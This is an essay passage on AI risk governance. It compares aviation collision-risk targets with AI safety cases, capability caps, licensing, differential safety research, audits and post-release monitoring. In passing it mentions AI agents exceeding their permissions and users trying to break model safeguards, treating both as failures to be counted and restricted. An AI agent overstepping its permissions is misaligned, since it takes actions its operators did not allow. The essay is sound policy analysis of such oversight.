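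Flying in the North Atlantic grew to a record 2.39 million hours even though the region missed its target. The estimated accident rate had improved from 33.1 the year before. Two long deviations accounted for 44% of the new estimate, but it would have been 12.4 even without them. There were no accidents, but a single year without one is very little evidence of safety, because at the estimated rate we would expect only one about every 19 years.

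In ICAO's April 2026 briefing, *Safety Performance Measures & Targets*, the region's safety group planned to review its calculation method and the "realism" of the target. The group has a reasonable case, since surveillance has improved and the old model is very sensitive to a few long events. But a limit can also weaken if the people who missed it get to revise both the measure and the target.

The target is also set per flight hour, so total risk can grow with traffic. With 2.39 million flight hours a year, a region exactly on target would have, on average, one fatal collision about every 84 years. If traffic doubled, the region could have one every 42 years and still be on target. Likewise, a limit on the harm from each use of an AI model would have to tighten as use grew to hold total risk steady.

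Airlines may use up more of the gain. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) studied halving the separation again and found that aircraft could in theory still meet the target by a small margin, though other problems remain, including jamming of satellite navigation signals.

### Whether AI risk can be measured well enough

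*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. A developer would have to argue that its systems had less than, say, a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during a fixed period of use. The limit would be lower for worse catastrophes, and a longer period would need a new assessment.

The difficulty is in calculating the 0.1%. Aviation analysts know how big aircraft are, how fast they fly and roughly how many are nearby, so they can turn minutes at the wrong height into a chance of collision. Nobody can yet do this for an AI agent that oversteps its instructions. Testing alone won't provide the probability either. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 tries without a failure, and for once in a million they need about 3 million. Those tries also have to resemble real use. Clymer and colleagues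 point out that they may not, because users as a group may put far more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its testers did.

I think a numerical limit is already practical for common failures. A company could count how often its agents exceed their permissions per million tasks, much as aviation counts height errors, and restrict the agents' use if the rate rose too high. For catastrophes, any number would rest mostly on somebody's judgement, but it could still be useful because the company would have to defend it and others could see when it changed.

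*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues that no level of reliability is good enough when a single failure would be permanent, which is also an objection to any fixed limit for the worst risks. It counts reliability in "nines" (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three), and each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. On this view, developers should keep adding nines and not treat the limit as an allowance. The North Atlantic has a similar goal of progressively reducing vertical risk, alongside its fixed target, but it missed that goal too in 2025.

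The company frameworks and laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly let developers decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit. The April 2025 version also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first announced the change and judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk but sets no limit on that risk. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define what risk they consider acceptable and to stay within it. These rules make it harder for a company to raise its limit quietly, but it can still choose a high limit to begin with.

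### Caps and licences

A regulator that can't measure risk can still limit capability. Trammell suggests pairing a safety requirement with a capability cap, which limits how far a developer can raise capability in response to the added safety. In his model with k = 1, doubling the safety work leads the developer to triple its capability, and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If capability is capped at its old level of 1, survival rises to 0.78. With a cap of 2 it stays at 0.61, and a cap of 3 or more has no effect.

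So a cap has to be fairly tight, and someone has to measure what it restricts. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, but RLHF made models much more useful with very little extra computing, so a cap on computing power would do little to limit that kind of improvement. A cap on the number of users, or on what an agent may do without approval, would fit the problem better, though either would also deprive people of some of the benefits of a better model. The most natural argument for raising a cap is that the systems have become safer, but a regulator that accepts this argument every time will allow the safety gain to be used up.

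Licensing deals with the dangerous valley, where a release is worthwhile for the company but not for everyone else. Guest and colleagues suggest that developers should need permission from a body whose interests are closer to society's before they build or deploy risky models. In the earlier example, the company would release its system at any accident risk below 20%, but society would gain only if the risk were below 4%. A licensing body that counted all the harm would refuse the system at a 10% risk and allow it at 2%.

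A government may not judge so neutrally, because it may want the tax revenue or the military advantage, especially if another country is close behind. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can fall into the valley too. Licences also don't stop developers who ignore them or thieves who copy a model, so Guest and colleagues also recommend restricting access to the largest computing clusters and protecting models from theft. They note that restricting computing could concentrate power in a few hands.

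Another of its proposals, a "windfall clause", would change the company's incentives by having developers give away profits above some very high level. If the company in the example had to give up half of its $10 million, it would release the system only at a risk below 10%, which is much closer to society's 4%. But the clause would not affect an ordinary release like this one, because the profits would be too low.

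### Choosing and sharing research

Researchers can choose which systems to make safer, even though they can't impose limits. Trammell advises them to favour work that improves the safety of the system a developer was going to deploy anyway, without making a more dangerous system safe enough that the developer is tempted to deploy it.

His model shows why this could work. In it, the developer with k = 1 and S = 2 deploys one unit of capability. A general improvement that doubles S lowers survival to 0.47, as before. If researchers instead find a safeguard that gives the same benefit up to one unit of capability but none beyond it, the developer's expected payoff at one unit rises from 1.21 to 1.56, while deploying more is still worth at most 1.21. The developer therefore stays at one unit, survival rises to 0.78, and the developer has more to lose by expanding than it did before.

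Few safeguards have such a sharp cutoff, and one that protects only today's models may soon be obsolete. Trammell also sees a case for working on more advanced systems, because fewer people are doing it and the work is less likely to replace someone else's.

He also recommends working in areas where developers will be slow to respond, and on improvements that people underrate. The extreme version would be to make a system safer in secret, but developers need to know about a method to use it.

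*X-Risk Analysis* instead recommends preferring methods without capability externalities. One example is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a model meets something unusual. More accurate models tend to be better at this, but researchers have found ways to improve detection without making the model more accurate. Guest and colleagues make a similar recommendation to governments and charities, but they argue that companies will pay for commercially useful alignment work themselves. They suggest funding research on models that avoid seeking power, for instance, though their reviewers sometimes disagreed about which projects qualified.

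One way is to use methods that improve safety without improving performance. These methods don't raise the performance limit, but they don't stop risk compensation either. In Trammell's model, S has no effect on usefulness, and the developer still expands. *X-Risk Analysis* considers the objection that safety work will create a false sense of security and bring releases forward. It replied in 2022 that many companies plainly had no credible safety effort, so the problem lay in the future. That reply is weaker now that leading developers cite their safeguards when they release models.

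The main argument against avoiding performance gains is that developers are most likely to adopt methods that improve performance. *X-Risk Analysis* itself says that designers will include more safety features if those features reduce performance less. Suppose one method halves the harm from each use and also improves the product, so every developer adopts it and use grows by 40%. Total harm falls by 30%. Another method also halves the harm from each use but makes the product slightly worse, so developers with only 40% of the market adopt it. Total harm falls by 20%, even though nobody takes more risks. The first method is better even though growth in use cancels 40% of its safety gain, and it would remain better unless use grew by more than 60%. If a law required every developer to adopt the second method, that method would be better, because total harm would fall by 50%.

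Another option, suggested by Guest and colleagues, is to sometimes share findings useful for both safety and capability only with people working on safeguards, perhaps through government AI safety institutes. As an example of how such findings spread, they cite a team that helped models handle longer texts and credited research on how models work internally. But secrecy goes against scientific norms and leaves fewer people to spot mistakes, so they expect it will often be the wrong choice. It also does little about risk compensation, because many people working on safeguards are employed by the companies that would take more risks in response to a safety gain.

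### Showing the risk that remains

A developer that hears only about an improvement may overestimate how safe its model has become. Evaluations and audits can correct this by measuring the remaining danger. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems, because outsiders have less reason than the developer to find a system safe. Guest and colleagues also want researchers to state whether a method that works on current models is likely to work on stronger ones.

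A safety case should do this too, but the developer writes it and may leave out dangers that the assessors also miss. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the assessors hear both sides, as in a trial. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed despite having a safety case.

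Better information can still encourage bolder deployment. In the earlier example, Trammell's developer believed S was 8 when it was 4, and survival was 0.17. An accurate audit would raise survival to 0.47. But if the developer had believed S was 2, it would have deployed one unit, with survival at 0.78, and the same audit would have lowered survival to 0.47. Audits reduce risk when developers are overconfident, which is probably the more common mistake, but could raise it when developers are more cautious than they need to be.

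Customers and governments can also become less careful because of a good audit result. It would help to publish the remaining risk next to the improvement and to state which uses the auditors considered.

Information alone won't stop a company that understands the risk and knows that others will bear most of it, so someone has to be able to act on what the auditors find. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep monitoring a system after its release and withdraw its certificate if new evidence undermines the safety case. Guest and colleagues add that developers should keep the ability to change or withdraw a model, for example by running it on their own servers. A company can't take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded.
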